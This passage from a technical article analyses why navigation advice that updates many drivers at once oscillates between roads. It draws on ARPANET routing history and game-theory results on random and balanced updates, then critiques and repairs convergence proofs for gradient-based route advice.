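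Ignoring one's own effect is essential, as the paper shows with an example of two travellers and two roads. Each road has a cost of 1 for a lone user and 0 when shared, and the travellers start on different roads. If each allows for their own effect, each tries to join the other, so they keep swapping roads and never meet. Impact-blind travellers stay where they are, because the other road appears to have the same cost. However, each would have a much lower cost if they joined the other, so the resting point need not be a Nash equilibrium. The paper argues that this difference matters little when there are many travellers. In ordinary traffic, impact-blind responses make matters worse and can cause cycles even under the sequential schedule. With 101 drivers split 51/50, one driver after another would move to the road that looks 0.1 minutes quicker and find that it no longer is.

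The researchers tested the method on a map of Stuttgart and its surroundings with 138,862 road segments. They used modelled demand ranging from 32,034 trips in a morning peak hour to 2.9 million in a week. Parallel updates reached equilibrium in fewer than 20 rounds, apparently regardless of the number of trips. The computation took about a second for the peak hour and a minute for the week. With one setting of the cost function, travellers shared each stretch of road with twice as many others as on their individual shortest routes, but their routes were 1.25 times as long.

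The researchers also used the results to plan bus lines for the morning peak. Carrying everyone separately by taxi took about 6,600 vehicle-hours. Buses planned around individual shortest routes, with taxis covering the rest of each trip, cut this to 2,641 at best, and buses planned around the shared routes cut it to 2,140. The researchers consider the bus model too simple for firm conclusions about real cities. It also leaves out congestion, so the fast convergence is weak evidence of how car traffic would behave.

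### Oscillation in the ARPANET

Computer networks had the parallel-update problem decades before navigation apps. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent data in small packets, and each computer, or node, along the way chose the next link. From 1969 the nodes routed packets along the path with the lowest estimated delay. Bertsekas (1979) reports in *Dynamic Behavior of Shortest Path Routing Algorithms for Communication Networks* that this scheme was prone to severe oscillations, because each choice of routes changed the delays that determined the next choice. To reduce these oscillations, engineers added a constant, called a bias, to the estimated delay of every link. This favoured paths with fewer links and steadied the routing, but made it much less sensitive to congestion.

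Bertsekas analysed a ring of nodes that all send data to one destination, either clockwise or anticlockwise. He proved that when empty links have zero delay and there is no bias, if the first update changes the routing, the network ends up in the worst possible outcome, alternating between sending all data clockwise and sending it all anticlockwise.

In one example with 16 nodes in a ring, the seven nodes on each side of the destination send one unit of data each, and the node opposite it sends almost none. Traffic stays evenly split between the two directions only if that node sends nothing. With even a tiny amount, the imbalance grows at each update, and by the fourth routing all the data goes the same way round. A large enough bias can damp the swings, and so can averaging delays over several past routings.

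The ARPANET adopted a new routing algorithm in May 1979. Each node measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds and reported significant changes to every other node. Bertsekas, who had worked on the design, attributed much of its stability in early experiments to this averaging. But *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (1989) found that the algorithm still oscillated under heavy load. Khanna and Zinky illustrate the problem with two regions joined by two identical links, which is almost the two-road example. If most traffic uses link A, the nodes report a long delay there and all switch to B. At the next measurement they all switch back, so half the capacity between the regions is always idle.

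Khanna and Zinky blamed the swings on simultaneous rerouting combined with large changes in reported delay. A busy link could look 20 times worse than a quiet one of the same speed, and nothing limited how much the reported delay could change from one update to the next. In light traffic this did little harm, because queues caused only a small part of the delay.

Staggering the updates would have required extensive changes to the network. A packet carried only its destination, not its whole route, so nodes using different link costs could send it in a loop. In July 1987, the engineers changed the reported costs instead. On a network of identical links, a busy link's reported cost could now exceed an idle link's by at most the cost of two idle links, and it could change by only a little more than half the cost of an idle link per update. In their model of an average link with enough demand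 to fill 75 percent of its capacity, the old measure diverted over 90 percent of the traffic and the new one less than 30 percent.

After the change, average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic had grown by 13 percent. Part of the improvement came from a change in the traffic, because the shortest available paths between senders and receivers were 18 percent shorter on average. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the improvement to steadier routing and better sharing of the load. Packet losses from congestion also dropped sharply. Their change limited the size of the oscillations but did not eliminate them.

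### How packets differ from drivers

The two-road model fits packets better than cars. Packets usually crossed the ARPANET in much less than a second, while the nodes updated delays every ten seconds or more, so traffic had fully responded to one set of routes before the next reading. A car trip can last through many updates, and a driver who has already passed the turning for road B can't take it. This limits how many drivers can switch at once, but long trips also mean traffic data may be out of date by the time drivers act on it.

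Packets also go wherever the nodes send them, whereas some drivers ignore advice or never ask for it, which can weaken a swing. Unlike the ARPANET's engineers, a navigation service can give two drivers with the same destination different routes, or update them at different times, without sending either in circles, because each app holds a complete route.

In some newer internet designs, senders choose the whole path their data takes, as drivers do. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has named oscillation a central obstacle to deploying these designs, according to *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer, Legner and colleagues, 2020). Researchers had already proposed cautious switching rules that keep traffic stable if everyone follows them, but Scherrer and colleagues proved that a selfish sender can do better by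 breaking such rules while the others obey. They therefore propose that network operators limit how fast senders can switch paths, or charge them for switching.

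## Does updating a random share of drivers cure the swings?

From a 60/40 split, updating each driver with probability 1/6 would move, on average, the 10 drivers needed to balance traffic, but the same probability is wrong for most other splits. The random schedule keeps the update share π fixed from round to round, so the service moves the same fraction of drivers even when traffic is almost balanced.

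### What a fixed share does

Suppose there are so many drivers that chance averages out, and let x be the share on the busier of the two identical roads. In each round, a fraction π of the drivers on the busier road get new advice and move to the other road. Drivers on the quieter road have no reason to move. The road that was busier now has a share of (1 − π)x. If that is less than half, the other road becomes the busier one, with a share of 1 − (1 − π)x.

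The same swing repeats if the new peak equals the old one:

x = 1 − (1 − π)x, so x = 1/(2 − π)

Once the busier road starts to alternate, each round multiplies the distance from this peak by 1 − π. Traffic therefore ends up in a two-round cycle unless it starts exactly at balance.

| Update share π | Split at each reading | Time on busier / quieter road (min) | Average time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
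| 1 | 100 / 0 | 20 / 10 (empty) | 20 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 16.67 / 13.33 | 15.56 |
| 0.1 | 52.6 / 47.4 | 15.26 / 14.74 | 15.01 |

The swings shrink as π falls, but they don't vanish. The delay they cause shrinks faster, because it depends on the square of the imbalance. Compared with an even split, the average driver loses five minutes at π = 1, 33 seconds at π = 0.5 and less than a second at π = 0.1. Updating a small share of drivers therefore nearly eliminates this delay on these two roads, but it corrects a large imbalance slowly. If everyone starts on road A and π = 0.1, road A remains busier for six rounds.

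Updating a large share of drivers can make the swings worse. If traffic starts at 60/40 and half the drivers update each time (π = 0.5), the next splits are 30/70, 65/35 and 32.5/67.5, and the swings grow until traffic alternates between 67/33 and 33/67. The size of these swings doesn't depend on exactly where the equilibrium is. If road A were somewhat faster and the equilibrium were 60/40, traffic would still swing between the same two splits.

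In the cycle, drivers gain nothing by following new advice. With π = 0.5, a third of all drivers leave the busier road in each round, where the trip took 16.67 minutes, and join a road that now takes 16.67 minutes too. The drivers they leave behind, whom the service happened to skip, have a trip of 13.33 minutes. Anyone who noticed this pattern would start ignoring the app. (This calculation doesn't describe Yang and colleagues' simulations, which use partial steps.)

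The same cycle appears in the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Reents, Metzler and Kinzel (2000), in *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, had each loser switch sides with a fixed probability and found the same peak. They also calculated the random scatter around it. With 10,000 players and a switching probability of 0.1, the peak is 263 players above an even split and the scatter has a standard deviation of about 50, so the cycle is easy to see. With 100 players, the peak is less than 3 players above an even split and the standard deviation is about 5, so the scatter hides the cycle.

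Reents and colleagues also showed that the swings stay small if the switching probability is inversely proportional to the number of players. If one player switches per round on average, the two sides typically differ by about 2.5 players, however many are playing. If 10,000 players chose sides by tossing coins instead, the typical difference would be about 100. But moving one driver per round is about as slow as the sequential schedule.

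### Settling by luck

With very few drivers, a random schedule can end the swings quickly. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* points out that when two players are stuck in a two-round cycle, one player's action from one round and the other player's action from the next form a Nash equilibrium. They would reach it if only one of them moved. For example, suppose two drivers both start on road A and the service updates each with probability 0.5. Each round there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them moves, so they separate after two rounds on average.

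Any finite number of drivers will also settle eventually. *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync* (Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues, 2013) considers games in which each player has some chance of acting in each round. Such a game reaches equilibrium with probability one if, from every starting point, some chain of best responses leads to an equilibrium. Congestion games have this property, called weak acyclicity, because Rosenthal's potential guarantees that best responses made one driver at a time lead to equilibrium. As long as π is above 0 and below 1, there is a chance that the service will pick only the next driver in the chain each round until the chain ends. This chance may be tiny, but it never drops below some fixed positive number, so the drivers will eventually reach equilibrium.

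This is consistent with the endless cycle in the table, which describes a population so large that chance plays no part. With 100 drivers, the swings stop when a round happens to split them exactly 50/50, because nobody then wants to move. At the peak of the cycle with π = 0.5, about 67 drivers are on the busier road and about 33 of them move, although only 17 would have to move to reach balance.

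We can estimate how long this takes. As long as the busier road alternates, drivers move independently of one another, so the number on the busier road follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/(2 − π). With 100 drivers and π = 0.5, the chance that exactly 50 are on that road is about 1 in 4,500 each round.

| Drivers | Average wait at π = 0.5 (rounds) | At one round a minute |
|---|---|---|
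| 2 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 100 | about 4,500 | 3 days |
| 200 | about 2.3 million | 4 years |
| 1,000 | about 10^27 | far longer than the age of the universe |

Each extra 100 drivers multiplies the wait before traffic settles by more than 360. If a smaller share of drivers is updated each round, the wait still becomes too long, but only with more drivers. At π = 0.1, 100 drivers settle in roughly ten rounds, but 10,000 drivers need about 130 million. A city's traffic therefore does settle with probability one, but that guarantee is almost useless to a service because settling can take so many rounds.

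Penna and Viennot proved that the wait grows exponentially in a related game. Their players form two equal groups, and each player wants to match the majority of the other group. If each player acts with a fixed probability p, a fraction 1/(2 − p) of one group can choose white while the same fraction of the other chooses black, and the two majorities can keep swapping colours every round.

They also proved that play settles in polynomial time if the probability is low enough relative to the number of people each player affects. The theorem covers games built from interactions between pairs of players, including the two-road example, where any two drivers on the same road add 0.1 minutes to each other's trips. For 100 drivers, it requires π to be below 1/198, which means updating at most about one driver every two rounds on average. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since π =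 0.1 also works well for 100 drivers. Penna and Viennot left open the exact probability at which settling changes from fast to slow.

### Matching the share to the imbalance

The service can avoid the cycle by moving fewer drivers as traffic approaches balance. Even-Dar and Mansour analyse such a rule, called BALANCE, in *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*. Its users send data over parallel links, but the links could equally be roads. If the busier of two identical links has L users and the other has d fewer, each user on the busier link moves with probability d/(2L), and nobody on the quieter link moves.

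In their example, one link has 400 users and the other has 200. The difference is 200, so each of the 400 moves with probability 200/800, or 1/4. On average 100 move, which would leave 300 on each link. The number varies, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a typical result might be 309/291. The difference is now 18, so each of the 309 users moves with probability 18/618, or about 3 percent. On average 9 move, give or take 3, which might leave 303/297. Within a few more rounds the split is likely to be 301/299 or exactly even. From 301/299, each user on the busier link moves with probability 1/301, and the chance that exactly one moves, which would even the split, is about 37 percent per round.

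BALANCE is fast because the error left after each round comes only from chance. If the rule aims to move d/2 users, the number who actually move is off by roughly the square root of d/2 or less, and the new difference is twice that error. A difference of a million therefore shrinks to about 1,400, then 53, then 10, which takes about two more rounds than starting from a difference of 200. Because each round reduces the difference to roughly its square root, the number of rounds grows as a double logarithm. Even-Dar and Mansour proved that two links reach equilibrium in an expected O(log log n) rounds for n users. The sequential schedule needs a number of rounds proportional to n when everyone starts on one link.

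With m links the bound becomes O(log log n + log m). The log m term appears because the process ends only when every link is balanced, and the slowest of many links tends to take longer than a typical one. Users leave a link only if its load is above average, and those who leave choose among the underused links in proportion to how far each is below the average. The rule also works for links of different speeds, with loads adjusted for speed.

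Research on minority games has also found that play can settle quickly. *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games* (2025) cites a settling time of log log N for an earlier strategy with random switching. In *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game* (2012), players choose their own switching probabilities to maximise their payoffs, and numerical evidence suggests that the time grows roughly as log N. Players who care only about the next day can get trapped at an almost even split, where no loser would gain by switching alone. A traffic service would want to stay at that split. An earlier version of the model instead had everyone switch with a fairly high probability whenever players got trapped, so that the same players did not lose forever.

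In BALANCE, users toss coins because no one is in charge of choosing which 100 of the 400 should move. A navigation service that controls all 400 could choose the 100 itself and reach balance in one round. Coin tosses are more useful when several services share the roads, or when each phone decides independently whether to request a new route.

The rule also requires knowing the right load for each link. This is easy to calculate for parallel links, but where routes overlap, the right load on each road depends on the equilibrium the service is trying to find. The rule requires current readings too, because a switching probability based on an old imbalance can move too many drivers.

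### Would drivers follow the rule?

Even-Dar and Mansour point out that a selfish user has a reason to disobey BALANCE. Suppose one of the 400 users on the busier link knows that the other 399 will each move with probability 1/4. On average, 299.25 of them will stay and 99.75 will join the 200 on the other link, making 299.75 there. By staying, the user expects to share a link with 0.5 fewer other users on average. If all 400 users reason this way, none of them will move.

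The incentive to disobey is small, since on two links disobeying never saves a user more than one unit of load. Even-Dar and Mansour also give a rule, Nash rerouting, that removes this incentive. On two identical links, each user on the busier one moves with probability (d − 1)/(2L − 2) instead of d/(2L). In the example this is 199/798, slightly less than 1/4. Each of them then expects 299.5 others on either link, so none gains by disobeying. Unlike a best response to the latest reading, this advice accounts for the moves other users are about to make. It settles as quickly as BALANCE, up to constant factors.

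A Nash rerouting always exists, but it gets harder to calculate as the number of links, m, increases. Even-Dar and Mansour's algorithm tries every combination of links that each group of users might choose, so its running time grows as 2^(m²), which is about 65,000 for four links and 10^30 for ten. BALANCE needs only simple arithmetic and comes within one unit of load of removing the incentive, so it is probably more practical for drivers who won't change route to save a few seconds.

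Both rules assume that every user adds the same amount of load. With unequal users, Nash rerouting can need at least on the order of √n rounds, even on two links. Even-Dar and Mansour's construction with 100 users has ten classes of ten, and each user weighs 10,000 times as much as a user in the class below. The heaviest class that is not yet evenly split determines which link is quieter, and all the lighter users move there together. The classes therefore settle roughly one at a time, from the heaviest down. Lorries slow traffic more than cars do, but by far less than a factor of 10,000, so the example shows that the fast bound can fail but is not evidence that it fails on ordinary roads.

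### Random order and arbitrary order

Drivers' phones might update at irregular times that follow no fixed probability, which is riskier than the random schedule. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, proved that if a game has two or more pure Nash equilibria (equilibria in which nobody randomises), some order of updates can keep players switching between best responses forever. Any group of players may update in a round, as long as every player keeps getting turns.

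The theorem assumes that each player has a unique best response, which depends only on what the others are doing. A more general version lets players react to a limited stretch of recent history, as long as they ignore their own past choices. The two-road example with 100 drivers meets these conditions. For each driver, the other 99 can't split evenly, so one road is always strictly better. The example also has many equilibria.

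The proof uses an idea from distributed computing. A pattern of routes is committed if every order of updates from it leads to the same equilibrium. If two committed patterns differ only in one driver's route, they become identical when that driver updates first, so both must lead to the same equilibrium. Changing one driver at a time can turn any pattern into any other, so if all patterns were committed, they would all lead to one equilibrium. That is impossible if the game has two equilibria, so at least one pattern must be uncommitted. Jaggard and colleagues then show that, from any uncommitted pattern, some sequence of updates gives any chosen driver a turn and ends in an uncommitted pattern. Repeating this gives every driver endless turns without traffic settling.

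They also show why both restrictions on memory matter. A player who always repeats their own last choice settles at once, even though there are two possible outcomes to settle on. In another example, player 2 copies player 1, and player 1 chooses β if player 2 has ever changed from α to β, and α otherwise. These two always settle on the same choice, but player 1 has to remember a change that may have happened long ago.

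Traffic on the two roads already swings forever under the parallel schedule, so the theorem adds little there. It matters more for games that settle when everyone updates together, as most of the simulated random games with three or more players did. Any of those games with two equilibria will never settle under some other order of updates.

Random updating can end the swings because an endless oscillation needs a suitable group of drivers to update in every round. With independent random draws, there is always a chance that the service will pick a different group and start down one of Rosenthal's chains to equilibrium. Every starting pattern in a congestion game can reach an equilibrium, but this is not true of all games, so random updating does not always work. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2011) describes a game with n players, three options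 each and two equilibria, in which only 4n + 2 of the 3^n starting patterns can reach an equilibrium. With ten players, that is 42 of 59,049.

A service might instead set a deadline, so that every driver gets an update at least once in every r rounds. This can help in some games, such as another of Jaggard and colleagues' examples, in which each player chooses x only if everyone else is choosing x, and otherwise chooses y. Play can continue without settling only if two neighbours update at a time, passing a single y around the group, which leaves each player idle for long stretches. A deadline shorter than n − 1 rounds makes this impossible. But a deadline doesn't stop the swings on the two roads, because they are worst when everyone updates in every round.

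### When drivers make mistakes

Estimated travel times are never exact, and drivers sometimes take the wrong road. Game theorists model this with noisy best responses, in which a player chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). A large β means few mistakes. If one randomly chosen player revises at a time in a potential game, then as mistakes become rare, the players spend nearly all their time in the patterns with the lowest potential. These patterns are always Nash equilibria, so a little noise can help players find a good one.

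This no longer holds when groups can revise together. Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, uses Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer's method for characterising long-run behaviour when any group may revise. Penna applies it to jobs choosing among m identical machines, which is the same problem as drivers choosing among parallel roads. When the number of jobs is one less than a multiple of m, every possible assignment of jobs to machines keeps a positive probability as mistakes become rare, even the one with all jobs on one machine.

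The proof does not depend on drivers making mistakes. With 99 drivers on two roads, the most even split is 50/49. A driver who left the fuller road would become the 50th car on the other, so both roads are equally good for that driver. In Penna's model, an indifferent driver might choose either one, so all 50 could move together and leave one road empty. Everyone could then move to the empty road, and from there any group could move back, so every split is reachable.

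The odd number of drivers matters a lot here. With 100 drivers, anyone who leaves a 50/50 split loses 0.1 minutes, so traffic leaves that split only by mistake but can return to it without a mistake. As mistakes become rare, traffic spends nearly all its time at 50/50. Also, "a positive probability" can be very small. All 50 drivers on one road are extremely unlikely to update and move in the same round.

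However, indifferent drivers can cause smaller disruptions quite often. If the service updates half of the 50 drivers and each picks a road by tossing a coin, about 12 leave at once and the split becomes roughly 38/61. The service can avoid this by leaving drivers where they are unless the other road is strictly better.

The results are more favourable without noise. Penna and Viennot cite a proof by Pierre Coucheney, Stéphane Durand, Bruno Gaujal and Corinne Touati that best responses in potential games reach equilibrium under a broad class of schedules called "separable", which allow some simultaneous moves. Like the theorem about random order, the proof does not guarantee that they reach it fast enough to be useful.

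### Copying other drivers

BALANCE requires users to know which links are overloaded. Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, study a rule that needs less information and works on networks where routes overlap. In each round, every driver picks another driver at random and looks at that driver's route. If copying it would save more than a small threshold, the driver switches with probability

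(λ/d) × (time saved ÷ current travel time)

Here λ is a small constant and d is the elasticity, an upper limit on how sharply travel times respond to traffic. For the usual road formula, d is 4, so a 1 percent increase in traffic raises travel time by at most about 4 percent. Dividing by d makes drivers less likely to switch where a few extra cars could cause a long delay. The probability of switching also falls as the routes' travel times become more equal, so this rule, like BALANCE, moves fewer drivers near equilibrium.

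Ackermann and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, the expected fall in Rosenthal's potential is at least half of the total time that the moving drivers expect to save. The potential therefore tends to fall in every round until no driver can save more than the threshold by copying another.

They also prove that traffic gets close to equilibrium quickly when all drivers have the same origin and destination. For fixed travel-time limits, the number of rounds until almost all drivers have travel times near the average grows only with the logarithm of the number of drivers. Waiting for the last few drivers to settle takes much longer, because drivers who can save only a little time rarely switch routes.

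The proof uses a very cautious λ, below 1/5,000. Starting from a 60/40 split between the two roads, with d = 1, the rule would move about three drivers per round if λ were 1, but only about one driver every 1,700 rounds if λ were 1/5,000. The result shows that simultaneous switching can be safe on overlapping routes, but a service would have to find a practical value of λ by experiment.

Copying can also leave a good route unused. If every driver leaves a route, nobody is left to copy, so it stays empty even if it becomes the quickest. Ackermann and colleagues show that a route is very unlikely to empty this way on parallel links whose travel time is zero when empty. For other networks, they suggest having drivers occasionally try a route at random instead of copying one, which leads to a Nash equilibrium in the long run. A navigation service has a map of all the roads, so it can consider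 unused routes without waiting for a driver to try them, provided it can estimate their travel times.

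## How large a step can each schedule take?

BALANCE and the copying rule limit how many drivers switch roads at once. A service that gives its advice as probabilities can instead update every driver's probabilities but limit how far they move. Yang and colleagues' service works this way, and the step size α largely determines whether its advice settles.

### Moving probabilities a little at a time

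Suppose the service tells each of the 100 drivers to take road A with probability 0.6 and road B with probability 0.4. The expected split is 60/40, so A takes 16 minutes and B takes 14. To update a driver's advice, the service first calculates a gradient, which is how fast that driver's expected travel time would rise as their probability of taking each road increased. For each road, this is the travel time plus the delay the driver adds to their own trip. On A it is 16 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 16.06, and on B it is 14 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 14.04.

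The service then subtracts α times the gradient from the driver's probabilities. With α = 0.05, this gives −0.203 for A and −0.302 for B, which are not probabilities. A step called projection replaces them with the nearest pair of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Here it adds 0.7525 to both, so the new advice is 0.5495 for A and 0.4505 for B. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

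On two roads, the procedure raises a driver's probability of taking the quicker road by α/2 for each minute of difference between the gradients. With α = 0.05, that is 2.5 percentage points per minute. If a step would take a probability below zero, projection sets it to zero.

On a larger network, the gradient for a route is the sum over its roads. In Yang and colleagues' design, roadside computers measure how full nearby roads are, share the figures with each other and send them to drivers' phones. Each phone already has its own driver's probabilities, so it can calculate the step without needing the advice other drivers received.

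### The parallel and random algorithms

Phones take these gradient steps under the parallel schedule in one algorithm and under the random schedule in the other. In the random algorithm, driver u has update share π_u, which can differ between drivers, for example because some areas have better roadside equipment. The step size in round n is α_n, which can also change from round to round.

Yang and colleagues state that if each driver's expected cost is smooth, and convex in that driver's own probabilities, then parallel advice converges to a Nash equilibrium and random advice does so with probability one. Convex means that the cost of a mixture of two pieces of advice is never more than the same mixture of their two costs.

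The names "parallel update" and "random update" come from research on mobile phones. In some networks, many phones transmit on the same frequencies, so each phone's signal is noise to the others. If one phone raises its power to make its signal clearer, the others have a reason to do the same. *CDMA Uplink Power Control as a Noncooperative Game* (Alpcan, Srikant and colleagues) treated this as a game and showed that both kinds of update are stable under specific conditions. *A power control game based on outage probabilities* (Alpcan, Başar and Dey, 2006) proved convergence when all phones take gradient steps together and when a random subset does. It argued that random updates are more realistic because phones can't easily synchronise.

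An earlier paper closer to traffic, *Routing into two parallel links* (Altman and colleagues, 2001), considers any number of users who send data over two links with linear costs. It proposes several ways for users to adjust their routing with very little information about one another, and examines whether these converge from starting points near equilibrium.

### Are drivers' costs convex?

Apart from the results credited to named papers, the checks, repairs and step limits that follow are original analysis.

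Yang and colleagues test for convexity by checking how much a driver's routes overlap. If travel times rise linearly with traffic (ζ = 1), no road can lie on more than two of a driver's routes. They say that steeper travel-time curves may need more analysis. Their network based on Sioux Falls fails the test because all three routes offered from node 1 to node 10 use the road from node 9 to node 10. They warn that costs there may therefore not be convex, although the advice still settled in their simulations.

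The warning is unnecessary, because costs are convex on any network if ζ is at least 1. Let y be a driver's expected use of a road, b everyone else's expected flow on it, and c the travel time. The driver's expected cost on that road is y × c(b + y). Its second derivative with respect to y is

2c′ + y × c″

where c′ is the slope of the travel-time curve and c″ is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Neither is negative when ζ is at least 1, so the cost on each road is convex in y. A driver's use of a road is the sum of their probabilities for the routes that include it, so the total cost is convex in those probabilities too, however much the routes overlap. The overlap condition is sufficient for convexity but not necessary.

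### Why convexity is not enough

Convexity means that a driver who moves alone can reduce their cost by moving against the gradient, but it does not ensure that drivers approach equilibrium when they all move. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y, with costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy. Each cost is convex in the player's own number, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. At x = 1 and y = −1, the first player's gradient is −1, so that player raises x. The second player's gradient is 1, so that player lowers y. Both move further away from the equilibrium.

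In related work on data networks, Orda and colleagues found that their convexity conditions guarantee a single equilibrium on parallel links, but not on general networks.

The proof for the parallel algorithm depends on a stronger property, monotonicity. Let P be the list of all drivers' probabilities, P* an equilibrium, and ∇F(P) the list of all drivers' gradients. The proof requires

∇F(P) · (P − P*) ≥ 0

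where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Because drivers step in the direction of −∇F, this inequality means that their steps, taken together, never point away from equilibrium. Yang and colleagues say it follows from the conditions in their proposition, but those conditions include only convexity. In a monotone game it does follow.

Fortunately, most road networks are monotone. With the usual travel-time formula, it is enough that on every road

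(ζ − 1) × √(sum of the squares of users' expected flows) ≤ 2 × total expected flow

To see why, suppose each user u changes their flow on a road by v_u, and look at how much the gradients change in the same direction. Divided by the slope c′, the change is

Σv_u² + (Σv_u)² + ((ζ − 1)/x) × (Σy_u v_u) × (Σv_u)

where y_u is user u's flow and x is the total flow, including drivers who don't use the service. The first two terms are never negative, but the third can be. Completing the square shows that the inequality above keeps the total positive unless every v_u is zero.

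The inequality always holds with linear travel times, because its left side is then zero. It also holds whenever ζ is 3 or less, because the square root of a sum of squares can't exceed the sum of the numbers themselves. For the common value ζ = 4, it holds on any road with a total expected flow of at least 2.25 cars. No driver contributes more than one car to a road, so the square root is at most √x, and 3√x is at most 2x once x reaches 2.25.

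Only almost empty roads can still violate monotonicity. When ζ = 4, a road can do so if one driver uses it and at least five others could join. But travel time on such a road barely responds to traffic, so the effect is tiny. In Yang and colleagues' Sioux Falls test, every origin-destination pair with users also has 40 other drivers, so the inequality probably holds there unless those drivers almost entirely avoid some road.

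### Gaps in the two proofs

Even for a monotone game, Yang and colleagues' proof that parallel updates bring the advice to equilibrium is incomplete. They show that the distance to equilibrium can grow in round n by at most an amount proportional to α_n². If these squares have a finite sum, the distance must converge to some number, but they have not shown that this number is zero.

Shrinking steps can leave some of the imbalance in place. Suppose everyone starts at 0.6 and the service starts with a step of 0.05 and halves it each time. The squares of the steps have a finite sum, as the proof requires. The first step leaves 49.5 percent of the imbalance and the second leaves 37 percent, but the steps soon become too small to remove the rest. The advice settles at about 53/47, with 28 percent of the original imbalance remaining.

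One of two further problems with the proof for random updates is that it applies the monotonicity inequality to each driver separately, although the inequality holds only for all drivers together. For example, if 99 drivers have a probability of 0.6 for route A and one has the equilibrium probability of 0.5, route B is quicker. With α = 0.05, an update then moves that one driver to about 0.45, away from equilibrium.

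The proof then requires a measure of distance to shrink by a factor γ every round. Yang and colleagues show only that γ is between 0 and 1 inclusive, but the proof ends by dividing by 1 − γ, so γ must be below 1. Showing that γ is below 1 would not fix the proof, because the measure includes the sum of the squares of all future steps. If it shrank by a fixed factor every round, the steps would also have to shrink at least that fast on average, like the halving steps that stopped at 53/47.

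Alpcan and colleagues use much the same argument in the 2006 paper on mobile phones, for updates with random errors, but impose conditions that make the factor less than 1. In effect, a phone's own power must affect its gradient more than all the other phones' power combined. A pricing term that penalizes high power helps meet this condition. Three or more drivers on roads with linear travel times can't meet such a condition. If a road's travel time rises by *a* minutes per car, a driver's own use changes their gradient at a rate of 2*a*, while the other N − 1 drivers together change it at a rate of (N − 1)*a*.

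The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for phones' power levels to settle. In one of Alpcan and colleagues' simulations, the levels settled even though the strongest received signal was 36 times the weakest, above their theorem's limit of about 4.3.

### Repairing the proofs

Both results can be saved with an extra condition on the steps. For the parallel algorithm, let D_n be half the squared distance to equilibrium, let G_n be the product ∇F(P) · (P − P*) in round n, and let L be an upper limit on the squared length of ∇F. Then

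D_{n+1} ≤ D_n − α_n G_n + α_n² L/2

Yang and colleagues drop the middle term because it can only reduce the distance, but keeping it completes the proof. If the squares of the steps have a finite sum, the last terms add up to a finite amount, so the sum of all the α_n G_n must be finite too. If the steps themselves have an infinite sum, G_n must then keep returning arbitrarily close to zero. Under the inequality for road flows above, G_n is zero only when every driver's expected use of every road matches the equilibrium. The advice must therefore come arbitrarily close to some equilibrium, and since its distance from that equilibrium converges, the distance must converge to zero.

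Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit but the sum of the squares is finite. They also assume that conditions on the road stay the same, since the argument measures distance to a fixed equilibrium. (With steps this small, advice responds slowly to later changes.)

This repair needs more than monotonicity. If one player's cost is xy and the other's is −xy, the game is monotone, but gradient steps move the players around the equilibrium instead of towards it. This doesn't happen in road networks because each driver's gradient also depends on that driver's own flow.

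For the random algorithm, the repair also needs a different measure of distance:

W = Σ (squared distance of driver u's advice from equilibrium) / (2π_u)

A driver with an update share of 0.1 moves in only a tenth of rounds, but W gives each move ten times the weight. The two effects cancel, so the expected value of W changes by at most −α_n G_n + α_n² L/2, as in the parallel case. This bound applies to all the drivers together, so it no longer matters that some individuals move away from equilibrium. A standard theorem about random sequences that tend to fall then gives convergence with probability one, under the same two conditions on the steps.

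### Safe constant steps

A service that has to respond to new conditions might prefer a step size that never shrinks. We can calculate how large it can be when travel times are linear. Suppose *N* drivers choose between parallel roads, and each car adds *a* minutes to the travel time on its road.

Under the parallel schedule, suppose every driver's probability for a road is too high by δ. The expected flow is then too high by Nδ, which adds aNδ to each driver's gradient. The driver's own use adds another aδ. A step of α therefore moves each probability back by αa(N + 1)δ, so the imbalance is multiplied by

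1 − αa(N + 1)

The imbalance shrinks only if this number is between −1 and 1, so α must be below 2/(a(N + 1)).

Under the sequential schedule, only one driver moves at a time. That driver's own use counts twice, once through the total flow and once directly, so a(N + 1) becomes 2a and the limit on α is 1/a. Under the random schedule, a driver who updates contributes 2a, and the other N − 1 drivers, who each move with probability π, contribute πa(N − 1) on average. More precisely, with linear travel times the game has a potential function that is quadratic in the probabilities, and its expected value falls in every round if α is below 2/(a(2 + π(N − 1))).

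| Schedule | Safe step, α below | With 100 drivers and a = 0.1 | Drivers updated per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1/a | 10 | 1 |
| Random, π = 0.5 | 2/(a(2 + π(N − 1))) | 0.388 | 50 on average |
| Parallel | 2/(a(N + 1)) | 0.198 | 100 |

The sequential limit is about 50 times the parallel one. For a driver who moves alone, a step of 5 reaches the best response unless projection cuts it short. A step between 5 and 10 overshoots but still lowers that driver's cost. On larger networks, it is enough to divide each limit by the product of the number of roads in the longest route and the largest number of one driver's routes that share a road.

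At α = 0.25, random updates are safe but parallel updates are not. If everyone starts at 0.6, the expected number of cars on road A changes like this:

| Round | Parallel | Random, π = 0.5 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0 |

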